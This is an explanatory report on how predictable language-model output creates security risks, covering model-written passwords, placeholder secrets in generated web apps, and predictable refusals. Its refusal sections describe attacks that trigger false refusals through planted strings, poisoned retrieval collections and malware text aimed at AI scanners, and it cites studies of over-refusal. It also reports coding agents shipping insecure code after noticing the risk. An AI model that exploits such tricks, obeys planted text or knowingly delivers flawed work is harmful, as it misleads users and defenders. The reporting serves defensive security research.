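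In 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky tested passwords from three chatbots with its own strength-testing algorithm and found 33% of ChatGPT's, 87% of Llama's and 88% of DeepSeek's too weak. Llama and DeepSeek sometimes wrote passwords shorter than 12 characters, so some of their failures were due to length rather than predictability. The newest model that GitGuardian names is Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable password test of later models.

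### When an attacker can use the weakness

Irregular's claim that a computer could crack these passwords in seconds assumes an offline attack. Services normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. An attacker who steals the hashes can scramble guesses on their own computer and look for a match without the service noticing. In a footnote, Irregular says it assumed a simple, fast hash and ignored limits on login attempts.

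Other hashes are deliberately slow. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) lists Argon2 and bcrypt as algorithms that make brute-force guessing much harder because each guess takes a lot of computation. If a guess takes a tenth of a second, one machine needs about 155 days to try all 2²⁷ possibilities and 29 hours to try 2²⁰. A hundred machines would need less than two days to try all 2²⁷. A properly random 98-bit password would be safe even with a fast hash.

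An attacker guessing passwords on a live login page has to send each guess to the service, which may lock the account after ten failures. If the password is equally likely to be any of 2²⁷ possibilities, ten guesses have about a 1 in 13 million chance of including it. These limits do little if the first guess is right a third of the time, so the frequency of the most common password matters more here than how hard the passwords are to guess on average. The attacker still has to find accounts whose owners used the right model in the right setup.

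Coding agents may include one protection against password guessing and omit another. In an April 2026 test by Amplifying, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both chose slow hashes for storing users' passwords when asked to build a login system. But Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* that none of the test's 12 sessions added limits on repeated requests, because nobody had asked for them.

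### When coding agents use a proper generator

One short command produces a properly random password, but Irregular found that coding agents often don't run it. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself, reasoning in one run that the request was too simple to need a tool. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes didn't, even at its highest reasoning setting.

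Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.6 usually ran the command, and so did Gemini CLI. But when Irregular changed "generate" to "suggest" in the request, both wrote the password themselves.

The wording of larger tasks also matters. Some agents tended to use a secure generator when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but might write the password themselves when asked to set up a server and then configure its main user. The person giving the second instruction may not have thought about passwords. Irregular reports these tendencies without counts, so it isn't clear how often any agent writes the password itself.

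The security writer Bruce Schneier found the weak passwords unsurprising but worried that agents acting alone will create accounts (Schneier 2026, *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*). OpenAI's Atlas browser already did this in Irregular's test, writing its own password when it signed up for the forum Hacker News.

Generating a password by running code is safe only if the code is sound. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models produce good random numbers with tools, but that generated code often sets a fixed seed (the generator's starting value), which makes the program print the same "random" result on every run. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of security flaws in generated code, also counts Python's ordinary random module as too weak for keys. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits warned in *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* that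 chatbots' passwords weren't random and that the code they wrote to generate passwords had serious flaws.

### How many are in use, and what the developers did

GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and classified about 28,000 of them (0.08%) as written by language models. It concluded that the problem is not widespread. The count is uncertain because GitGuardian doesn't report how often its method mistakes an ordinary password for a model's. An error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 34,000 false matches, more than the total it found.

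Some of the attributions are certainly correct, since 41 of the 8,700 code changes containing passwords attributed to Anthropic's models listed Claude as a co-author. The count could be too low, because GitGuardian set strict thresholds and looked only at public code. Passwords on public GitHub pages are exposed even if nobody could have guessed them, so the number of model-written passwords in private systems matters more, but nobody has measured it.

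Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News, which also contacted OpenAI. None of the three companies replied to Gizmodo before it published its article. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav asked the companies to instruct their models to use a tool to generate passwords, as a person would use a calculator. Opus 4.6 was a step in that direction from Opus 4.5.

Gemini 3 Pro did warn users not to rely on its password, on the grounds that the password had passed through servers. Irregular says this misrepresents the risk. Server exposure is also a real risk, since GitGuardian notes that a password from a chatbot may end up in log files before anyone uses it, but the warning would give a user who trusted the server no reason to reject the password.

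## Secrets, logins and flaws repeated across generated applications

A model that writes a whole web application also has to fill in secret values, such as the database password and the key that protects users' logins. Models often write a stock phrase that the developer is meant to replace later. If the developer doesn't replace it, anyone who can guess the phrase has the password or key.

### Twenty thousand generated applications

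Bogdan Calin works for Invicti, a company that sells security scanners for websites. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), he had models write 20,656 web applications from prompts alone, a practice called vibe coding, and did not edit the code. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, and some smaller models.

Models tend to produce the same few applications when given similar requests. To get more variety, Calin asked several models for lists of themes, technologies and requirements, combined the lists into a large set of prompts, and varied the temperature, as he explains in Invicti's podcast *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025). He also asked for production-ready applications.

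Calin then ran automated scanners over the code, which raised thousands of alerts. He roughly estimates that 20 were real, because many were duplicates and he checked only some by hand. He also read a few dozen applications in full. Familiar flaws such as SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, were rarer than he expected, especially in code from the larger models.

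The applications shared values in their configuration files. One placeholder secret appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Several models used it, but each also repeated secrets of its own. GPT-5's most common one was a short phrase, while Claude Sonnet's was a reminder to change the secret in production. Many applications had the same default logins, typically a made-up email address and a very simple password. They also used the same few web addresses for login and registration, which saves an attacker from having to look for them but isn't a flaw in itself.

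The 5.7% is the share of applications that contained the value anywhere, including as a database password or an access key, so an outsider could not necessarily have taken over all of them. But the figure also combines applications from all the models. A model's most common value probably appears in a larger share of the applications that model writes, and an attacker who knows which model a developer used would try that value first.

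### What a signing secret protects

When someone logs in, many web applications give the browser a token, a short piece of text containing the user's identity and permissions. The browser sends the token with every later request, so the user doesn't have to keep logging in. Because users can edit anything stored on their own computers, the server adds a signature, a code calculated from the text and a secret that only the server should have. When the token comes back, the server repeats the calculation and accepts the text as true if the signature matches.

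An outsider who knows the secret can sign a token that identifies them as an administrator, and the server can't tell it from a token it signed itself. Strong user passwords don't prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need a password. On the Invicti podcast, the host compares this to a teenager having a machine that prints driver's licences.

Calin confirmed the problem on one of his own applications, a restaurant ordering system written by GPT-5, by getting from a customer's account to the administrator's dashboard. The application handled its database queries safely and checked a user's role before letting them change an order, so an automated scan that looked only for coding mistakes could easily have passed the application.

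### Placeholders that nobody replaces

Placeholder secrets are a different failure from the weak passwords that Irregular studied, which looked random. Anyone who reads the configuration file can see that a placeholder needs replacing. The model has learned to put this kind of phrase there, and the developer ships the application without changing it.

Calin blames the training data, since public code is full of examples with made-up secrets. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes the habit passing from one model to another when code written by leading models was used to train others to write safer code. Many of the examples dealt with logins and had passwords or keys written directly into them, known as hard-coded credentials. The trained models kept hard-coding credentials, although the training reduced most of their other common flaws.

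Insecure code that models read while answering a request seems to influence them less than their training does. *SoK* (2025) showed six models an example of insecure code, which raised the rate of flaws in the models' own code by only 1.0% to 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. One example is a mild test, though, so this is limited evidence.

How often models hard-code credentials varies by programming language. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists hard-coded credentials among the most common weaknesses, at 7.2% in Python and 27.8% in Java. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), they made up between 10% and 30% of the vulnerabilities in Java code from five models.

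Calin doubts that AI companies can easily fix this, because models are bad at producing random values. He has noticed newer models putting the application's name into the placeholder, which makes it less common but not much harder to guess. But a model could avoid producing the secret itself by writing a program that generates one the first time it runs, or that refuses to start until the owner supplies one.

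Even such a check can be flawed. A public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), describes a flaw in PraisonAI Platform. If the operator hadn't set a signing secret, the program used a default that anyone could read in its public source code. The program skipped its safety check on development copies, and it treated every installation as a development copy unless the operator changed that setting. An outsider could therefore sign in as any existing user, including an administrator. Version 0.1.4 fixed the flaw. The record notes a working demonstration but no attacks, and it doesn't mention whether a model wrote the code.

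### Live sites and public repositories

Calin's applications were made for research, so his figures don't show what people put online. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied real applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for the traces that Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, leave in a project. They kept the 9,041 projects in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the changes. About 11% of these were live on the internet, and from those they picked 200 web applications at random.

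AI agents audited the code, and another agent checked the suspected flaws with harmless probes of the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining case separately. They confirmed 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical severity.

Some of these flaws were leftovers, much like Calin's placeholders. Deng and colleagues attributed 174 (14.7%) to designs meant for a demonstration, such as fixed demo keys. Another 50 (4.2%) came from unfinished temporary code, including a login page that didn't check the password and had a note to add the check later. A further 72 (6.1%) came from steps left to the user, such as replacing default credentials. The researchers did not count placeholder signing secrets separately, so the number of live applications with one is still unknown.

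More studies have measured leaked keys, a related but different problem. An attacker has to find a leaked key, which is a real, unique secret left in view, but can guess a placeholder without seeing any code. RedHunt Labs' *Echoes of AI Exposure*, an undated study by a security company, covers about 130,000 live sites made with 13 vibe-coding platforms. One in five sites exposed at least one secret in the files it sent to visitors' browsers. The company's count of 25,000 unique secrets deliberately leaves out generic and easily guessed values, so it would miss most placeholders.

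Some of the exposed keys were probably harmless. Google uses the same key format for cheap and expensive services, and only about 300 of the Google keys that RedHunt Labs found worked with Gemini, where a stranger could run up a bill.

Ordinary websites leak keys too. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a December 2025 scan by the security company Intruder that found about 42,000 exposed tokens in roughly 5 million applications, or fewer than one per hundred applications. That is far below one in five, but the two scans looked for different kinds of keys, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of the general web, found that 67% of the exposed credentials were in plain text.

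GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers 1.94 billion commits (saved sets of changes) that developers made public on GitHub in 2025. Of the commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits.

Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, but by December it had fallen to 13, about the same as for people working alone. The annual rate of 3.2% is slightly higher than the August peak, which is impossible if GitGuardian counted both the same way. Part of the early gap arose because Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as people's for much of the year, which left more room for mistakes. GitGuardian stresses that developers decide what to publish, and that some of them paste in the keys themselves.

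### How often the same flaw returns

Deng and colleagues also tested whether an agent would make the same mistake again. They chose 70 of their confirmed flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the security problem. They repeated this three times for each flaw in each of eight setups, 1,680 runs in total, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had reappeared.

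| Setup (210 runs each) | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 23.8% |
| Agent with added security guidance | 11.9% |
| Request for code ready for production | 11.0% |

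The original projects were built with Claude Code and Lovable, and the replays used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so many of the mistakes weren't specific to one company's model. Using the strongest model instead of the mid-range one made no real difference. The detailed requests did worst, probably because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Similarly, a placeholder marked for the developer to change signals the risk but leaves it in the code.

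Calin, of Invicti, saw few injection flaws, but Deng and colleagues found at least one in 54% of their applications. Calin's prompts may help explain the difference, because they asked for production-ready applications, and that wording cut the rate of returning flaws by more than half in the replay test. Deng and colleagues also examined larger projects, with a median of about 8,250 lines of code, that agents had revised over several days. Calin's results probably make the models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

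Individual flaws seem less repeatable than invented package names. Identical runs gave different results in 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and setup. The published totals imply that the flaw came back all three times in only 63 to 103 combinations, or 11% to 18%. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of invented package names came back every time, even over ten tries. Both tests covered only mistakes that had already happened once, which makes the rates look higher.

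### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

A visitor to a website can see features such as login, file upload and payment, but not the code behind them. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether these features can predict flaws in the code. They had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications of several files, and ran two code scanners over them. For each model, they recorded which scanner findings tended to appear with each of 59 visible features, then used those records to predict the findings in applications written from new prompts.

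With one scanner, at least one prediction was correct for 69.4% of the applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. With the other scanner, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. Getting at least one right is fairly easy, because the method predicted about five to eight types of flaw per application. For five of the six models, at most 36% of the predictions were correct.

Random guessing is also easy to beat. A better baseline would be predicting a model's most common flaws for every application, whatever its features. Kordonsky and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the most common findings from the test, and their method kept its advantage.

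The researchers also scored how often flaws recurred. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 31% to 51% for the same feature in different programs, and from 12% to 36% for reworded requests. Scores were higher across different kinds of application (42% to 59%) than within one kind (28% to 46%). The researchers conclude that models have general coding habits. It is odd, though, that unrelated applications should share more flaws than related ones, and the two scores may not measure quite the same thing.

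Several models seem to share many of these patterns. When the researchers used one model's records to make predictions for another, the share of findings they caught fell by 16.4 percentage points. The ratio they report implies a drop from about 62% to about 46%. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would therefore still catch roughly three quarters as many findings, so using a different model may do little to remedy this kind of software monoculture.

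The study's main weakness is that it predicts scanner alerts, and Calin found that nearly all of the alerts he checked were false. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's to be insecure patterns. Calin was stricter because he asked whether anyone could exploit the flaw in practice. Scanners can also repeat their errors. A scanner that misreads a common way of writing a login page will raise the same false alarm on every application written that way, and the alarm will look like a recurring flaw.

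Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, report even more overlap between models. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same three office tasks, such as emailing a list of people, and counted 17 types of flaw in the resulting nine scripts. Nine types appeared in code from all three models, and 14 in code from at least two.

This is weak evidence, because each model wrote each script only once and nobody confirmed the flaws by hand. The researchers told the reviewer, Claude Code, to list at most five problems per script, and it listed 45 in nine scripts, the maximum allowed. A reviewer that always lists the maximum, perhaps by choosing the same common flaws, would report a lot of overlap even between quite different scripts.

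Other comparisons show less agreement between models. Calin found secrets, logins and addresses that were common to many models, but no coding mistakes that were. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked seven models for a small program that displays images. Gemini's version could have let a visitor read other files on the server, while IBM watsonx's version used a function that prevents this.

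### People copy defaults too

Developers were shipping applications with well-known secrets long before models wrote code. Invicti's scanner had a list of tens of thousands of common signing secrets before Calin added the ones from his study. Official instructions sometimes encourage this. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for MCP, a standard for connecting AI tools to other services, often recommend putting keys into configuration files. The company found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked.

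Calin did not include applications written by people for comparison, so his study can't show whether 5.7% is unusually high. People copy defaults from many different tutorials, while a few models now write a large share of new applications. Lovable alone reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. This probably concentrates the defaults on fewer values, but nobody has measured it.

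The best-controlled comparison is of single functions, the small units that make up a program. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions and asked three families of models to write their own versions from the descriptions. The models' functions were about half as long and more uniform in style. In Python and Java, scanners found more security problems in the models' functions than in the human versions, and more severe ones. In C, the human functions had more high-severity problems.

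AI code was therefore more uniform in all three languages, but it wasn't always less secure. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models saw only a short description, while the human versions came from projects that people may have corrected over several years. Newer models still make security mistakes. Scanners flagged security issues in about a third of the code that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for 600 tasks, which Improta and colleagues had chosen because they were prone to problems.

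*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributes them to shared models. The study covered the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, and used software to estimate which code AI had written. That software may be more likely to label repetitive code as AI-written, including templates that people copied from each other. The study also found that people still wrote most of the security-critical configuration in the popular projects. Placeholder secrets are therefore probably a bigger risk in small applications written entirely by a model than in popular projects.

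Morkonda and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that disagree about whether AI makes code less secure overall. One found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, another found no significant difference, and the third found that models did about as well as people.

According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which used public GitHub data, developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than commits written by people. But developers usually undo changes that cause visible problems, and an application with a placeholder secret works normally until someone guesses the secret.

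## Refusals that follow a predictable pattern

Language models also repeat themselves when they refuse requests. The refusal boundary separates the requests a model answers from those it declines, such as a request for help building a bomb. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to draw this line by judging the user's intent from the request, then either helping fully or refusing outright.

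Developers have good reasons to make a model's refusals consistent. It is unfair if two people ask the same question and only one gets help. A company that builds a product on a model needs to know which of its customers' requests the model will refuse, and an auditor who tests a request today needs the result to hold tomorrow. But when refusals are consistent, people who want forbidden answers can also learn which requests the model refuses, as can people who want to cause a refusal on purpose.

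### Blocking a service with its own safeguards

A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Someone who can reliably cause false refusals can stop a service from working for its users, which security engineers call a denial of service.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested an attack on safeguard models, which screen each request before the main model answers it. They assumed the attacker could add text to the template that a user's software sends with every request. A program searched for short, harmless-looking strings that would make the safeguard label every request unsafe. On Meta's Llama Guard 3, strings of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of harmless requests.

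That search used the safeguard's internal workings, which are public. When the program had access only to the safeguard's answers, the strings it found got about 85% of requests blocked when placed at the start or end, and 51% when placed at a random position. On GPT-4o, the same method never got more than 15.5% blocked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step protects GPT-4o, but GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so the cause is unclear. Strings found on Llama Guard 3 worked on 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2 but on only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o, so an attacker gains a lot from knowing which model is in use.

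An attacker who can already change a user's software could do worse things than cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues reply that a string of odd words in a template is harder to notice than a program that crashes.

Other attacks don't require access to anyone's software. Many companies connect a model to a large collection of documents. A search program finds passages related to each question, and the model answers from them. Outsiders can sometimes add to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that one planted document could make such a system refuse a particular question, although these documents were easy to detect.

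Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, did this on a larger scale. They planted passages containing forbidden requests in three collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, then asked eight models ordinary questions that the models had answered before the attack. With one planted passage per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the questions in one set and about 25% in the other two. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 97%, 69% and 58%. The planted passages made up at most about 0.11% of a collection.

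These passages also told the model to focus on the forbidden request, so the results measure prompt injection as well as overcautious refusals. All eight models are several generations old.

Anthropic published a test string that made Claude refuse every time, so that programmers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get this string into a support ticket, a log file or a shared chat could stop Claude from responding. If the application sent the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, one copy of the string blocked every later reply until somebody removed it. Malware authors also used the string. Anthropic had changed the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer works.

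### Malware that tries to make its reviewer refuse

Many development teams now ask a language model to inspect a software package before they install it. In June 2026 the security company JFrog found a new version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The worm's main file opened with a passage that had no effect on the program but was designed to look like something a model must refuse, so that the reviewing model would stop before it reported the hidden code below.

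This works only if the scanning software treats a refusal as a clean result. For *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several models through chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a locally run model. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the hidden code.

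Cohen attributes the difference to a separate safety filter that some services put around the model. In the blocked cases, the model had started to describe the malware before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The test covered one file, and Cohen does not say how many times it was repeated. Results also vary with the setup. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that planted text that did nothing when the program ran had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests.

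Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, covered the trick in a related campaign that same month. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, an article from the security company ESET, describes a similar comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

How often it works is less clear. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them contained text meant to influence AI reviewers, but much of that text used other tricks, such as claiming that the file was harmless. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

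This predictability also helps defenders. The model must be able to read the text planted to trigger a refusal, so an ordinary text search can find it, and few legitimate programs contain such text. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) adds that conventional malware detection still works on these files. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and checking the file another way.

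### Recognising a model by its refusals

Companies often don't disclose which model their product uses. An attacker who finds out can choose strings, passwords or package names to suit that model, but asking the model to identify itself is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models gave their own name correctly, and several gave the name of another company's model.

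Refusals can help identify a model, because each model tends to have its own stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation, and 72% of them were identical. Llama 3.1 8B used a different sentence, also with little variation. Newer models tend to give reasons and vary their wording more, so refusals are probably becoming less useful for identifying them.

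Pasquini and colleagues compare refusals to the error messages that help an attacker identify a computer's operating system. An application's standing instructions can change a model's tone or give it a false name, but they rarely change its response to a harmful request. The researchers considered about 50 questions of several kinds, including harmful requests, and chose the eight that worked best together. They then trained a small classifier on the answers of 42 model versions, running under many instructions and temperatures. It identified the correct version more than 95% of the time.

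The classifier relied only partly on refusals, and it had to choose among models it had already seen. An operator could replace every refusal with its own standard sentence, but the answers to the other questions would still give clues about which model produced them.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusing produces a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity. The pattern remains when somebody modifies the model and differs between unrelated model families, so a developer could protect its work by using the pattern to show that another company's model derives from its own.

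### Counting false refusals

Safety training often increases false refusals. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that most models refuse more harmless requests as they get better at declining harmful ones. This increase isn't inevitable. The paper's own training method left false refusals unchanged or slightly lower in all but one small Gemma model, where they rose slightly.

Published refusal rates can be low. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 913 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. A Mistral 7B model refused 1.33% of them, and a model built with the paper's safety method refused 1.86%. Neither is a widely used model. The paper counted a reply as a refusal only when its opening resembled a phrase on a list of standard refusals, so the count would have missed refusals with unusual wording.

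Searching for phrases can also overcount refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studied how models treat people who defend computer systems, searched replies for common refusal wording. The search agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time and found more refusals than they did. A helpful answer that includes a warning about misuse can trigger such a search. Churilov's refusal counts are also too high, but because they include empty answers.

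A model that answers everything has no false refusals, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily good. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research. As a control, it added 15 requests that a well-trained model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and gave each one to every model five times. Without these requests, it is hard to tell a model with good judgement from one with weak safeguards.

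### When the same request gets different answers

The boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers is less stable than it appears from a single test. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model responded to each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the replies did not all get the same label.

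| Model | Label changed across 5 replies at temperature 0 | Label changed across 5 replies at temperature 1 | Label changed across all 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, rather than a refusal and full help. Some were labelling errors. Two judges agreed on only 89% of the replies that both labelled, and at least nine of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge. Small rounding differences in the hardware probably explain some of the rest.

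The instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. These percentages need some caution, because the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories together would contain about 132 unstable requests, more than Larsen reports for any single model. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, which may have put some in more than one category.

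Auditors usually test each request once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of 20 replies to the same request 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends testing each request once at temperature 0, three times at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

A random refusal boundary isn't harder to exploit than a predictable one, even though a random password is harder to guess. A password protects an account because the attacker can't see it, whereas someone who asks a model for something sees immediately whether it refused and can ask again. If a model fully answers a particular harmful request 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a full answer at least once. If the model always refuses that request, asking again doesn't help.

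Randomness also affects honest users unevenly. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question 5% of the time, about one in 20 people who ask it gets no help, and that person may not realise the refusal was an accident. Larsen tested only harmful requests, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

More randomness doesn't always make each attempt more likely to succeed. Larsen's models gave the fewest full answers at temperature 1, about 3%, possibly because their replies had become less coherent. Randomness can also make a safeguard less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues randomly altered requests to disrupt the planted strings, fewer attacks succeeded, but Llama Guard caught less than 30% of genuinely unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

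### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's alternative is to stop basing the decision on the apparent intent behind a request. Yuan and colleagues show why with two prompts that asked for exactly the same technical information. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one whose purpose was unclear and refused the one with more malicious wording, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in either case.

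Yuan and colleagues' method, safe completions, trains a model to choose among three responses. The model answers harmless requests fully, gives general information without practical details when a full answer would be risky, and declines with an explanation and alternatives when it can't help safely. It still refuses when somebody states a clear intention to cause harm.

During training, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the training favours it over the other two.

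OpenAI built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other version on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other version. They found its answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time.

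The difference was larger between two released models. GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its design, training data and general ability, so the improvement can't be attributed to safe completions alone.

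In the controlled comparison, safety also fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives credit for safety advice and alternatives. OpenAI's own models did most of the grading.

Safe completions may not make a model's behaviour less predictable, because the model still limits how much detail it gives and people could learn that limit too. Yuan and colleagues collected four replies to each prompt but reported average scores, not how often the four disagreed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious and keeps the existing refusal boundary, changing only the refusal by adding an explanation and constructive suggestions.

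For an automated malware reviewer, a partial answer would be much better than a refusal, because it could still include a warning that the file looks dangerous. But training the model to give partial answers won't help if a separate filter deletes its answer, as happened in Cohen's tests.

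## Whether more varied output reduces the risk

If an attacker gains when a model gives many people the same wrong answer, developers could try to make the answers differ. They could raise the temperature, word requests so that the model strays from its usual answers, or spread requests over several models. Operating systems offer a good precedent, as they have used randomness against attackers for more than twenty years.

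### Random memory addresses

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered positions, or addresses, in memory. Some bugs let an attacker make the program jump to an address they choose. On older systems, a program often loaded at the same addresses on every computer, so an attacker could find the right one on their own machine and use it against everyone. Address space layout randomisation prevents this by having the operating system choose new positions, usually each time the program starts. An attack prepared in advance then sends the program to the wrong place, which normally crashes it. A guess has a one in 65,536 chance of succeeding with 16 bits of entropy (65,536 equally likely positions), and about one in 268 million with 28 bits.

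Address space layout randomisation works because a program runs equally well at any of the positions the operating system might choose, and because the attacker can't see which one it chose. Bugs that reveal an address weaken the defence, since an attacker can use one known address to work out the positions of everything loaded alongside it.

Varied output reduces the risk when there are many acceptable options, the attacker can't see which one was chosen, and the choice is hard to predict. Language models usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Nearly all the package names a model could make up are wrong, so choosing among them at random would almost always give a wrong one. If a model refuses requests at random, the person asking can see whether it refused. Any string will do as a password, but a model generates some strings more often than others, and anyone who can query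 it can find out which.

### What a higher temperature does

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, which gives about 70%, 22% and 7%. Entropy rises from 0.52 bits to 1.12, compared with 1.58 for an even choice among three. However, an attacker who guesses the most likely option still succeeds 70% of the time, and min-entropy rises only from 0.15 bits to 0.51. At a temperature of 4, twice the highest value that OpenAI allows, the same guess would still succeed 53% of the time.

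All three options in that example could be acceptable, but a real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and at many steps most of them are wrong. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but a higher temperature raises the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. The table shows an invented case with one usual answer, ten valid alternatives and 10,000 invalid tokens.

| Temperature | Usual answer | Ten valid alternatives, together | 10,000 invalid tokens, together |
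|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

The valid alternatives gain a little at first and then lose ground again, while the invalid tokens take over.

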